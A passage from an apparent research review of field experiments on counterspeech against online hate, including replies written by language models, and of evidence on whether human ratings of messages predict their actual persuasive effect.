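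One of the bot's messages offers some sympathy and then says "please don't offend anybody". Another calls the recipient "bro". They don't mention what the person said and they make no argument, so they would probably score badly on CSEval's scales for relevance and coherence. The messages on Twitter are similar, and most are a sentence or two that would fit hundreds of posts. If these replies have any effect, then a reply doesn't need a specific argument to have one. None of these studies tested whether specific arguments would do better.

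### Less hate or less posting

Senders can post less hate because they talk about other people differently or because they post less about everything. In the 2021 experiment, the empathy group sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets and 91.6 fewer tweets in all. Since the xenophobic share did not change significantly, the messages may have just made people tweet less. The targets would see fewer hateful posts either way, but a reply that also discourages harmless posts, such as those about football, has a drawback. Hangartner and colleagues asked researchers to watch for such "chilling" effects, and Gennaro and colleagues later found only limited evidence of one.

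A much larger trial in Nigeria shows a similar pattern with a different kind of message. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 users of X, formerly Twitter, who had posted, shared or liked hateful posts about Nigerian ethnic groups. For 20 weeks, the treatment group was eligible to see advertisements containing a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance. The advertisements were not replies, because users could receive them without posting anything hateful.

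Hateful posts fell by 2.5% in the treatment group compared with the control group (p = 0.032), and total posts fell by 4.6%. The difference between the two falls is not statistically significant, so the trial can't show that the videos reduced hateful posting in particular. Only 45.8% of the treatment group received a video advertisement. If the videos had no effect on the rest, they reduced hateful posts by about 5.5% (2.5 / 0.458) among the users who received one. About 75% of the reduction remained over the following four months, whereas Munger's effect had faded within two months.

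The reduction came mainly from people who had posted relatively little hate. Jahani and colleagues found that hateful posts fell by 3.2% among users whose share of hateful posts had been below the median, with no significant change among the rest. This is discouraging for counterspeech, which by definition goes to people who have just posted something hateful. The videos may still have limited the reach of people who post hate. Across 400 accounts that participants had often reposted, each additional percentage point of an account's audience in the treatment group was associated with 2.9% fewer hateful reposts by participants.

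The 5.5% reduction is much smaller than the one-third reduction in the 2021 experiment. A personal reply may well be more effective than an advertisement, but sample size probably explains part of the gap. The 2021 estimate for xenophobic tweets had a standard error of about 0.7 posts, so it had to reach about 1.4 posts, or 35% of the control group's average, to be statistically significant. An experiment of that size would almost certainly miss a true effect of 5%, and any significant estimate it did produce would be large even if the true effect were small.

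### Findings that recur

There seems to be no meta-analysis of the field experiments on counterspeech. Pooling them would be awkward because one study counted uses of a single slur, another counted slurs against Shia Muslims, and a third measured personal attacks of any kind. The table below compares the results. "Unclear" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

| Strategy | Source | Deletion of the hateful post | Later hateful or abusive posts |
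|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy or perspective-getting | Hangartner and colleagues | 8.4 points more | 1.3 fewer in four weeks, borderline |
| | Gennaro and colleagues | 3.2 points more, borderline | Unclear |
| | Munger | Not measured | 0.26 fewer slurs a day in week one, from one of four kinds of account |
| | Bilewicz and colleagues | Not measured | Down from 2.5% to 2.0% of comments, not randomised |
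| Perspective-taking, both versions | Gennaro and colleagues | 3.2 to 4.4 points more, borderline | Unclear |
| Disapproval | Gennaro and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear |
| | Bilewicz and colleagues | Not measured | Down from 2.3% to 1.7% of comments, not randomised |
| Reminder of norms | Bilewicz and colleagues | Not measured | Down from 2.1% to 1.4% of comments, not randomised |
| Humour | Hangartner and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear |
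| Warning about friends and family | Hangartner and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear |
| Shared religion, endorsed | Siegel and Badaan | Not measured | 6.4 fewer in the period to day 30 |
| Shared religion without endorsement, or shared Arab identity | Siegel and Badaan | Not measured | Unclear |

The best-supported finding is that telling senders how their words feel to the people they attack makes a few more of them delete the post. Two randomised experiments support this, but their teams overlap and no independent team has repeated the test. It is much less certain that replies reduce hateful posting for long. In the randomised experiments, the clearest reductions each came from one specific combination: a white account with many followers in Munger's study, and a religious appeal with an endorsement in Siegel and Badaan's. Nobody has directly replicated either result.

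The studies don't consistently rank one strategy above another. Disapproval did at least as well as empathy on Reddit but had no clear effect on Twitter, and one experiment that compared several perspective messages found no clear difference between them. A developer training a model on these results would have a modest reason to prefer an empathetic reply to silence, but almost no basis for choosing between two empathetic replies to the same post.

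## A field test of replies written by a language model

A language model can write a new reply to each post instead of repeating a stock message. Bär and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure how such replies change the behavior of the people who wrote the posts. They conclude that the replies are ineffective and "may even backfire". The result matters for choosing a training target because Meta had trained the model they used, Llama 3 70B Chat, on people's preferences between replies.

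### Five groups of senders

Between 7 June and 26 July 2024, the researchers searched Twitter/X for posts containing words from a list of slurs and related terms, then read the matches to check that they were hateful. They kept people who had posted at least five times in the past week, left out likely bots and randomly assigned 2,778 senders to five groups. They later dropped 99 accounts that had gone private or been suspended, and 15 people who opted out after learning of the experiment. That left 2,664 senders, an average of about 530 per group.

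One group received no reply. Each sender in the other four groups received one reply, which either warned of consequences or appealed to empathy, and was either generic or contextualised. The researchers wrote five generic warnings and five generic appeals. The warnings said that employers, relatives and friends may see what people post, or that a post can lead to legal trouble. One of the appeals asked the sender to imagine the same words aimed at someone they loved, and spoke of building "a kinder world".

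For the contextualised replies, the researchers gave Llama 3 the post and asked for two or three short sentences, 30 to 40 words in all, that related directly to the post's content. They also instructed the model to work out why the post was harmful before writing and to avoid confrontational language. The model answered a two-word insult against Islam by saying that such speech can lead to discrimination and violence against Muslims and can damage the sender's reputation. It told someone who had called Joe Biden a Nazi that the label was disrespectful to the millions who suffered under the real Nazi regime.

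The researchers checked the tone of every reply. They posted the replies from accounts with unisex English names and a history of harmless posts, which gave no sign that a machine had written anything.

### What the senders did next

The table gives the average for each group over the following two weeks. The last column is the percentage change in the average toxicity of a sender's posts, compared with the two weeks before the reply.

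| Reply | Senders who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per sender | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Contextualised warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Contextualised empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |

The generic warning has the best figure in every column. Contextualised empathy has the lowest deletion rate and the largest rise in toxicity, but the second-lowest number of later hateful posts.

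Random groups are never perfectly alike, so Bär and colleagues also estimated each difference with a regression:

y = α + θt + βx + ε

Here y is the outcome for one sender, and t is 1 if the sender received the reply being tested and 0 if the sender was in the comparison group. The reply's estimated effect is θ. The term x is what the researchers knew about the sender beforehand, including the number of followers, earlier hateful posts and earlier toxicity, and β is the weight of each of these characteristics. α is a constant, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. If one group happened to contain more people who often post hate, its raw average would be high whatever reply it received. The regression corrects for this.

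Four of the regression estimates have p-values below 0.05.

| Comparison | Outcome | Adjusted difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualised empathy and no reply | Deletion | 2.89 percentage points lower | 0.0345 |
| Generic warning and no reply | Later hateful posts | 1.03 fewer | 0.022 |
| Contextualised warning and generic warning | Later hateful posts | 0.84 more | 0.032 |
| Contextualised empathy and generic empathy | Change in toxicity | 2.80 percentage points higher | 0.048 |

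### Whether the replies backfired

A reply backfires if senders behave worse than they would have with no reply. Of these four results, only the first shows this for a model-written reply. It is one of six comparisons between the model's replies and no reply (two kinds of reply, three outcomes). If the groups were equal in size, it reflects about 20 deletions after contextualised empathy and 38 in the control group.

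The generic, human-written appeals to empathy had almost the same result, lowering deletions by an estimated 2.62 points (p = 0.055). Bär and colleagues call this significant in their discussion, although it just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. So if some senders did become more stubborn, they were probably reacting to the appeal for empathy and not to a machine's wording.

The third and fourth results compare the model's replies with generic ones, and a reply can do worse than a generic one without doing any harm. Senders who got a contextualised warning posted 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got a generic warning, but the generic warning reduced hateful posts by 1.03 compared with no reply. Together, the two estimates imply that senders who got the contextualised warning posted about 0.2 fewer hateful posts than those who got no reply, a difference that could easily be due to chance.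 None of the four replies changed toxicity significantly compared with no reply.

Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons. For each of the three outcomes, they compared four replies with no reply and two contextualised replies with their generic versions. The Bonferroni correction, a strict safeguard against chance findings, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.003. The lowest of the 18 p-values is 0.022, so none of the differences is statistically significant after this correction. None is significant after the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment either.

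Some of the replies probably still had an effect, but the data are too limited to tell which ones, or even in which direction. If none had an effect and the 18 tests were independent, four or more p-values would fall below 0.05 only about 1% of the time. However, the tests overlap heavily (12 of them use the same control group), so one unusual group can produce several low p-values at once.

The raw averages and the regression also give different results in places. From the raw averages, Bär and colleagues infer that hostility rose after generic empathy and contextualised warnings, because senders who received these replies wrote 0.13 and 0.09 more hateful posts, respectively, than the control group. In the regression, senders wrote fewer hateful posts than the control group after all four types of reply. In the raw averages, deletions were 0.59 points higher after a generic warning than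 in the control group. Bär and colleagues describe the regression estimate for this effect as positive too but print it as −0.83%, so either the description or the printed figure must be wrong.

The gap in toxicity between the two kinds of empathy message shrinks from 6.75 points in the raw averages to 2.80 in the regression. Percentage changes are unstable for people whose earlier posts were mild, because a rise from 0.02 to 0.04 on Perspective's scale counts as 100%. A few such people could account for much of the raw gap.

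An additional analysis compared subscribers to Twitter/X Premium, whose posts the platform promotes, with other senders. Contextualised empathy seemed to work less well on subscribers, both for hateful posts (p = 0.012) and for toxicity (p = 0.024). Generic empathy also worked less well on subscribers for toxicity (p = 0.049). These comparisons are in addition to the first 18, so they need at least as much caution. In the same analysis, the difference between contextualised and generic warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107), though that estimate covers only non-subscribers.

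Other writers have repeated the headline finding without these limits. Rogers reports that the model's replies were associated with an increase in hateful posts, but the adjusted estimates show slightly fewer after both kinds of reply than after no reply. The paper has changed little. Bär and colleagues posted a second version in November 2024, three days after the first, and in August 2026 the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where they work, still listed it as a preprint.

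### Explanations for the weak results

Bär and colleagues suggest that senders recognised the model's replies as machine-written and felt deceived. They cite research in which readers could more easily tell that a model had written a text when it was tailored, and other research in which people reacted badly to empathy from a machine. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) mentions studies that found counterspeech less persuasive when a machine wrote it than when a person did.

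The results only partly fit this explanation. Contextualised replies did worse than generic ones in five of the six raw comparisons, though one of those gaps is just 0.2 percentage points. In the sixth, senders wrote about one fewer hateful post after contextualised empathy than after generic empathy. That difference is nearly as large as the one in the opposite direction for warnings. Nobody asked the senders whether they suspected that a machine had written the replies. They might have suspected it of the generic appeals too, since these contain lines such as "Let's choose to heal."

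The experiment can't separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of tailoring, because no group received tailored replies written by people or generic replies written by the model.

The warnings also differed in content. The generic ones are mostly about what the sender stands to lose. In the published examples, the model's warnings begin by explaining what is wrong with the post, and most leave the risk to the sender until the end. The model was following its instructions, which were to explain the harm first. A sender could take the generic warning as advice and the model's as a telling-off. A person who followed the same instructions might have done no better.

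A second possible explanation is that the platform has changed. Bär and colleagues cite reports that Twitter/X has become more hostile, and think that people there may now face fewer repercussions for what they post. *X under Musk's leadership* (2025) also describes substantial hate on the platform. Such a change might explain why appeals to empathy seemed to lower deletions in 2024 after raising them in the 2021 experiment, but it doesn't explain differences between replies sent on the platform in the same weeks.

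The platform is only one possible explanation for the change since 2021. The celebrity videos that Jahani and colleagues tested slightly reduced hateful posting on X in Nigeria between November 2023 and April 2024, so people who post hate there can still be influenced. The empathy messages had also changed. In 2021 they named the group under attack and told senders that its members were hurt, but the generic appeals of 2024 name no group. The posts were different too, because the 2024 search terms included "nazi", "terror" and "parasite", and some of the resulting posts insulted a politician or a financier. It is hard to answer such posts with an appeal on behalf of a minority.

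The deletion rates may also be biased. The researchers needed time to check and post each reply, and some senders must have deleted their posts before the reply arrived. Bär and colleagues don't say what they did with these people. Dropping them only from the reply groups would make every reply appear to discourage deletion. The 7.7% rate after generic warnings suggests that any such bias was small, unless the warnings prompted enough deletions to offset it.

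To reliably detect a rise in deletions from 7% to 10%, Bär and colleagues would have needed more than twice as many people in each of their five groups. They doubt that their sample was too small to detect modest benefits, because it was larger than those of earlier experiments, but "ineffective" is still too strong a conclusion. The contextualised warning in particular may have a modest benefit.

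### Preference training and the missing ratings

There is only indirect evidence that people would have approved of the replies that failed in this experiment. Llama 3 had learned to write what people prefer. Its replies were polite and addressed the post, and the researchers had checked their tone. They would probably do well on CSEval's scales for relevance and aggressiveness. In the study by Cima and colleagues, crowdworkers found some contextualised replies more persuasive than generic ones, but those were different replies.

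Nobody rated the quality of the replies that the senders received. Bär and colleagues surveyed 500 people, but asked only whether they recognised the human-written and model-written warnings as warnings. Respondents recognised both kinds equally often. A reader can recognise a warning and still think it clumsy, preachy or false, so the survey doesn't show whether people would have preferred the model's replies to the generic ones.

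The experiment also did not vary the model's training, so it cannot show whether preference optimisation helped or hurt. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign senders to receive replies from the same model either before or after that stage, with the same prompt. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in kind between its replies and Llama 3's, but they compared only the texts, not their effects.

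An easier step would be to rate the existing replies. Bär and colleagues have released their data, and if these include the text of the replies, annotators could score them and check whether senders who received higher-rated replies behaved better afterwards. Annotators would have to compare replies that answered similar posts, so that differences between the senders did not distort the result.

The experiment gives developers a reason for caution. Replies written by a capable preference-trained model with a detailed prompt, and checked by a person, did not clearly outperform five stock messages. Field evidence so far does not support the assumption that tailoring helps, though most readers of the two kinds of message might share it. Llama 3 dates from 2024, however, and a newer model or a different prompt could give a different result.

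### Bystanders' reactions to a declared bot

One field test of model-written counterspeech took place a year before this one, but it measured the reactions of other readers instead of the sender's later posts. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, used GPT-4 to answer Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. For each tweet, the system picked the three most relevant articles from a collection of 23 that the team had vetted, and GPT-4 drew on them to write a reply. In August and September 2023 the team posted 753 replies from an account that openly identified itself as a bot, and left 729 similar tweets unanswered. Their measure of engagement was

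E = increase in likes / increase in views

Among original tweets that gained at least ten more views, engagement was 23% lower in the group with replies, at 2.7 likes per 100 views compared with 3.5. The other three subsets showed no significant difference. Engagement was 8% lower for original tweets that gained at least 100 more views. For hateful tweets that were themselves replies, it was 8% higher with the ten-view minimum and 16% lower with the 100-view minimum.

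The one positive result is fragile. Podolak and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027, apparently from a one-sided test for a fall, and a two-sided test would give about 0.054. They also withheld some replies that were poorly written or contained false claims. This removed the tweets they were written for from the reply group, but equivalent tweets stayed in the control group.

The bot's replies also drew more discussion. Original tweets with at least ten more views received 0.81 replies per 100 views, not counting the bot's own, compared with 0.32 in the control group. The team didn't analyse what those replies contained. They could have been objections to the hateful tweet or attacks on the bot, so the increase could be good or bad.

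### Private conversations with chatbots

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a private conversation instead of a public reply. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities and invited people to talk to a chatbot after a moderator or an automatic filter had removed one of their toxic comments. The researchers randomly assigned the 893 people who agreed either to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, or to a control group that had no conversation.

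The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and many users found them condescending. Foote and colleagues then rewrote the prompts so that the chatbots were more casual and asked about online behaviour in general. The share of conversations in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%. One participant called the conversation "cathartic" and promised to spread less toxicity.

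Over the four weeks after the comment's removal, however, neither version significantly changed how toxic people's comments were or how often moderators removed them. People who had reflective conversations improved no more than those who had not. Foote and colleagues suggest that participants may have told the chatbot what they thought they were expected to say, or may have meant what they said but failed to act on it. People with a more toxic record also had more hostile conversations, so the good conversations may have been mostly with people who had little to change.

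This trial is closer than the Twitter/X experiment to a case where approval and effect diverge, because the researchers judged the same conversations whose effects they measured. But they judged how users responded rather than the quality of the chatbot's messages. The invitation also changed between the two versions, and acceptance fell from 20% to 9%, so the second version probably attracted different people. With 893 participants across seven groups, the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

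### Votes on replies, and a trial in progress

A Reddit experiment with human-written replies is a useful contrast because it recorded both how readers judged the replies and what recipients did next. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) had bots answer personal insults with one of 35 prepared messages between November 2019 and April 2020. Other users' votes favoured joking images and remarks such as "abandon thread", while direct scolding was among the less popular approaches.

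Among people who had often insulted others, the joking images were associated with more insults over the next week and the scolding with fewer. This pattern reverses when Hemphill and colleagues measure insults as a share of all the person's comments, so approval and effect appear to diverge only when insults are simply counted. Votes are also a loose measure of quality, since readers may vote for whatever amuses them.

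A trial by Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues, described in *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, could add evidence on replies that a model has refined for particular qualities. AI agents repeatedly revise the prompts to make the replies more persuasive, more emotionally engaging and more likely to be shared. The researchers then post the replies under randomly chosen pro-Russian posts on X and track likes, reposts and views. The pro-Russian posts are not necessarily hateful, and the outcomes concern bystanders rather than senders. The trial was still running when the paper was written, and the researchers do not appear to have published results.

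## Whether judges can tell which message will work

Designers of health and political campaigns have long had to choose messages before knowing their effects. They commonly show drafts to members of the intended audience, ask how persuasive each one seems, and use the one with the highest rating. Researchers call this rating perceived effectiveness, and they call the change the message produces in attitudes, intentions or behaviour actual effectiveness. Unlike counterspeech researchers, campaign researchers have often measured both for the same messages. Their raters also have an easier task than most judges of counterspeech, because they usually belong to the audience and are asked directly about persuasion.

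### How often the higher-rated message wins

In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages that had been scored for both judged and actual effectiveness. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of them, which O'Keefe reported as not significantly different from chance.

O'Keefe's verdict looks reasonable, though it is a close call. Out of 151 pairs, 58% is 87 or 88 correct picks. If the pairs were independent, coin tosses would land at least that far from an even split about 7% of the time for 87 and 5% for 88, so a simple binomial test puts the result right around the usual 5% threshold. But the pairs were probably not independent. The same review gives rank correlations for 35 studies, which suggests that many pairs came from the same study. A study of three messages yields three pairs, but if A beats B and B beats C, then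 A must also beat C. The 151 pairs therefore hold less information than 151 coin tosses, so the evidence that judges beat chance is weaker than the binomial test implies.

Ratings could still be useful. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 66%, and allowing for their overlap would widen it. But across the 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05.

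Chance errors in the measured effects also make judges look worse than they are. If ratings and effects both follow bell curves, the share of correct picks is

1/2 + arcsin(r × q) / π

Here r is the correlation between ratings and true effects, and q is the correlation between true and measured effects. If q is 0.7, even a perfect judge would appear to be right only 75% of the time. A judge who appeared to be right 58% of the time would have an r of about 0.36 and would pick the truly better message in about 62% of pairs. A developer might still find such a judge useful, but the judge would often be wrong.

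### Correlations across people and across messages

Earlier evidence had looked much more favourable. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 correlations between perceived effectiveness and attitudes. The average was 0.41 after correction for attenuation, which raises a correlation to what it would be if both questionnaires were perfectly reliable. With reliabilities of 0.8, for example, a raw correlation of 0.33 becomes 0.41. Noar and colleagues later combined six studies that followed people who had seen anti-smoking messages. Ratings of the messages correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and at 0.20 with attempts to stop smoking and similar behaviour.

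These correlations compare people, so they show that someone who rates a message highly tends to have a more favourable attitude afterwards, or to be more likely to quit. A campaign designer needs to compare messages, to find out whether the one with the higher average rating has the larger average effect. O'Keefe made up scores for 12 people to show that the two comparisons can give opposite results. Each person sees one of three messages, and each pair of numbers gives that person's rating of the message and then a score for how much it persuaded them.

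| Message | Rating and persuasion score for each person | Average rating | Average persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (48, 52), (58, 62), (68, 72), (78, 82) | 63 | 67 |

The correlation between rating and effect is 0.96 across the 12 people. Across the three messages it is −1.00, because message A has the highest rating and the smallest effect.

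The arithmetic shows how this happens. The sign of a correlation depends on a sum of products, one for each person:

(rating − average rating) × (persuasion − average persuasion)

Here the sum is 1,468. Differences among people who saw the same message contribute 1,500, and differences among the messages contribute −32. The messages barely affect the total because their averages are at most four points apart, whereas people's ratings of any one message differ by up to 30 points. Real data are probably similar in this respect, because smokers differ from one another far more than two anti-smoking advertisements differ in their effects.

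Across people, ratings can correlate with behavior even when the messages have no effect, because a rating may depend more on the rater's readiness to change than on the message. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting may find an advertisement convincing and then quit as planned, while a committed smoker calls the same advertisement stupid and keeps smoking. O'Keefe cites many findings that fit this explanation. Non-smokers rated anti-smoking messages higher than smokers did, people who had received the HPV vaccine rated messages about it higher than those who hadn't, and people at high risk of drug use gave low ratings to every kind of anti-drug message.

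In the 2018 review, O'Keefe mistakenly treated a strong correlation across people as evidence that ratings can pick the better message, and later called that reasoning "simply wrong". Some studies that researchers cite in support of ratings could not have tested this. In one, on HIV testing, every participant saw the same three advertisements and booklet, so the study could not compare the effects of different messages.

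The same problem exists in counterspeech. Suppose a researcher asked senders whether they liked the replies they received, and those who liked the replies deleted more of their posts. Senders who already regretted their posts might have liked the replies and deleted the posts whatever the replies said.

Preference pairs avoid part of this problem. When one annotator compares two replies to the same post, the annotator's general sympathy for counterspeech applies to both and largely cancels out. But the developer still doesn't know whether the preferred reply works better. The closest evidence is O'Keefe's 58% figure, which comes from other kinds of message.

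### Evidence in favour of ratings

O'Keefe's review drew three replies in the same year. Joseph Cappella defended perceived effectiveness as a reliable, valid and efficient measure. Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, based their argument on the success of actual campaigns. Noar, Barker and Yzer pointed out that the studies differed widely in their questions and designs.

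The argument from successful campaigns is the weakest of these. A campaign can choose its advertisements by their ratings and then reduce smoking, but the rejected advertisements might have done just as well. Noar and colleagues have a better point, because an average over many different questions could hide one that does predict which message will work.

A later trial gives some support to that idea. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either anti-vaping advertisements or control videos over three weeks. They asked the adolescents to rate both the message itself, including how well it might get through to a viewer, and its potential to change behaviour. The advertisements got higher ratings than the control videos on both, and the adolescents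 who saw them were less susceptible to vaping at the end of the trial. In the statistical analysis, the ratings of potential behaviour change accounted for all of the advertisements' effect, while the ratings of the message itself accounted for only a small part.

This suggests that it matters what developers ask raters. Adolescents can report whether an advertisement puts them off vaping, but an annotator of counterspeech has to guess how a reply would affect somebody else. The trial was also an easy test for ratings, because it compared anti-vaping advertisements with control videos, and most people could have guessed which would discourage vaping more. It doesn't show that ratings can predict which of two anti-vaping advertisements would work better.

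People's ratings of how persuasive messages are may not show which one will work best. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated many short COVID-19 messages and found several significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then randomly assigned people to see one of four messages or none. All four increased people's intentions to follow public health guidance compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently did better than a standard public health message. One that appealed to reciprocity had looked promising, but it showed no significant advantage when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

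Ratings may therefore work well for separating a real attempt at persuasion from something irrelevant, but poorly for ranking competent attempts. Preference optimisation relies heavily on that ranking once a model can write fluent, civil replies.

### Predictions by political professionals

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether people who write persuasive messages for a living are better at judging them. They used 172 messages from campaigns on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three of the issues or no messages, then asked everyone for their opinions. They measured each message's effect as the difference between the groups.

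Next, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted those effects. The practitioners made about 15 predictions each and the public about three. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Members of the public expected people to be more persuadable than they were, and once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described issue experts did no better either.

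This is strong evidence against relying on professional intuition, though some of the professionals' apparent failure may come from noise. The experiment collected 67,215 opinions, or about 390 per message, including those of people who read nothing. With so few readers per message, luck must have affected which messages came out ahead, and even a perfect forecaster would sometimes have looked wrong. The experiment also measured opinions just after reading, which are easier to shift than what people post over the next month.

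The messages' effects may be too similar for anyone to rank. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments on 617 American campaign advertisements. In the 2018 races, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In the 2020 presidential race, the average was 0.8 points and the standard deviation was 0.3. Hewitt and colleagues also coded each advertisement's tone, messenger, use of facts and emotional appeal. These features explained little of the variation, and some that predicted success in 2018 didn't in 2020. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) similarly found small and inconsistent differences across 1,149 studies of 30 ways to vary a message.

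A scale like CSEval's is based on the assumption that certain features make replies more effective. If those features matter as little, or as inconsistently, as the features of political ads do, even an annotator who applies the scale perfectly will predict effects poorly.

Forecasters did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and members of the public predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans and Democrats, compared with a baseline message. Their predictions correlated with the measured effects, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the public, though all three groups overestimated the effects. With only seven messages, this is a much narrower test than Broockman and colleagues ran. The experts' advantage may also come partly from overestimating the effects by less, which wouldn't help anyone choose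 between messages.

### Crowdworkers' ratings of counterspeech

Cima and colleagues collected a very large set of ratings of counterspeech to test whether a reply seems better when the model writing it has seen more than the hateful or abusive comment. They had Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, answer 128 toxic comments from five political communities on Reddit, each under 36 configurations. The configurations varied the fine-tuning data and the context in the prompt, which could include earlier messages in the conversation, ten past comments by the same user, or a summary of that user's style and interests.

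The researchers first ranked all 36 configurations with automatic measures of the text, such as readability, toxicity and word overlap with the toxic comment. They grouped the contextualised configurations into three families: those that adapted to the conversation or community, those that adapted to the sender, and those that did both. They took the best and worst from each family, added the unmodified model as a baseline, and picked 20 typical replies for each of these seven configurations.

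Cima and colleagues then recruited 2,444 crowdworkers who saw only the comment and the reply, and 2,353 who also saw some of the context. Each person rated 14 replies for relevance, truthfulness, suitability as counterspeech and other qualities. Two of the questions were about persuasion: whether the reply would get the comment's author to return civilly, and whether it would make the whole conversation civil again.

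In the first group, a version given the earlier messages and the sender's past comments beat the baseline on suitability and on persuading the author. In the second group, a version given only the earlier messages was significantly better at persuading the author. Neither version was fine-tuned. The four fine-tuned versions did worse than the baseline on almost everything except sounding human.

Many of the fine-tuned replies were barely counterspeech. Depending on the version, between 36% and 91% of them neither appealed to a norm nor gave the commenter any instruction. One answered a comment about political slogans with "I think it's more about the color than anything else." The crowdworkers were right to mark such replies down, but this is again the easy kind of judgement. Most of the large differences in ratings are between versions that reliably attempted counterspeech and versions that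 often didn't.

Among genuine attempts, raters seem to have preferred the familiar tone of a moderator. About 90% of the replies from versions without fine-tuning contained a stock moderation phrase, and raters scored these versions highest even though they also found them the most machine-like. Bär and colleagues suspected that senders on Twitter/X resented replies that seemed to come from a machine. If so, crowdworkers would be approving a style that puts senders off.

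The moderator's tone is also a real example of a correlation that depends on whether we compare systems or replies from the same system. Across the seven configurations, the use of imperatives correlated at 0.93 with average suitability. Within each configuration, no such feature of tone correlated above 0.20 with the ratings. Tone therefore helps explain which system people prefer, but it is little help in predicting which of that system's replies they will rate highly.

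Individual crowdworkers hardly agreed at all. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.004 over the seven questions, which is barely above chance. The average of many ratings can still be informative, because personal quirks cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability of one:

k × α / (1 + (k − 1) × α)

Treating alpha as the reliability of a single rating gives a rough estimate of how reliable the average scores are. If the ratings were spread evenly, each reply in the first group received about 244, so its average score has a reliability of about 0.5. Each configuration had ratings from all 2,444 people, so its average has a reliability of about 0.9. That would explain why the two groups of crowdworkers ranked the configurations in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.62). By the same estimate, a developer who bought one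 such rating per reply would be training a model almost entirely on noise. Expert annotators agree with each other much more, as they did in CSEval, but they are fewer and cost more.

The automatic measures ranked the seven configurations quite differently from the crowdworkers. The rank correlation was −0.05 with the group that saw no context and −0.43 with the group that did. Seven configurations make only 21 pairs, so at −0.43 the two rankings agreed on six pairs and disagreed on 15. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 24% of the time. The researchers had also chosen most of the configurations from the extremes of the automatic ranking. The result is a good reason not to trust the automatic measures, but only weak evidence that they tend to rank configurations in reverse order.

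Neither ranking shows which replies work. Cima and colleagues state that they measured how persuasive the replies seemed to third parties, not whether the replies persuaded anyone, and they call for field studies.

### Rating replies and then sending them

An experiment could settle the question by measuring both the judged quality and the effect of the same replies. Researchers would write a set of replies, have annotators rate them, and send each one to a randomly chosen group of recipients. They would then correlate the replies' average ratings with their measured effects. The experiment would need many replies as well as many recipients, because the correlation is calculated across replies.

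Noise in either score pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of effects)

For an outcome such as deletion, the reliability of the effects is

σ² / (σ² + p(1 − p)/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects, p is the deletion rate and n is the number of senders who receive each reply. Suppose that 8% of senders delete their posts and that σ is two percentage points. That is about half the increase in deletions that Gennaro and colleagues found for their perspective messages, and the spread among political advertisements was also very roughly half their average effect. With 100 senders per reply, the reliability of the effects is only 0.35. A true correlation of 0.5 would then show up as 0.30, even with perfectly reliable ratings.

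The table shows the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level under these assumptions.

| Number of replies | Senders per reply | Total senders | Expected correlation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.30 | 24% |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 0.43 | 79% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.30 | 85% |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.30 | 99% |

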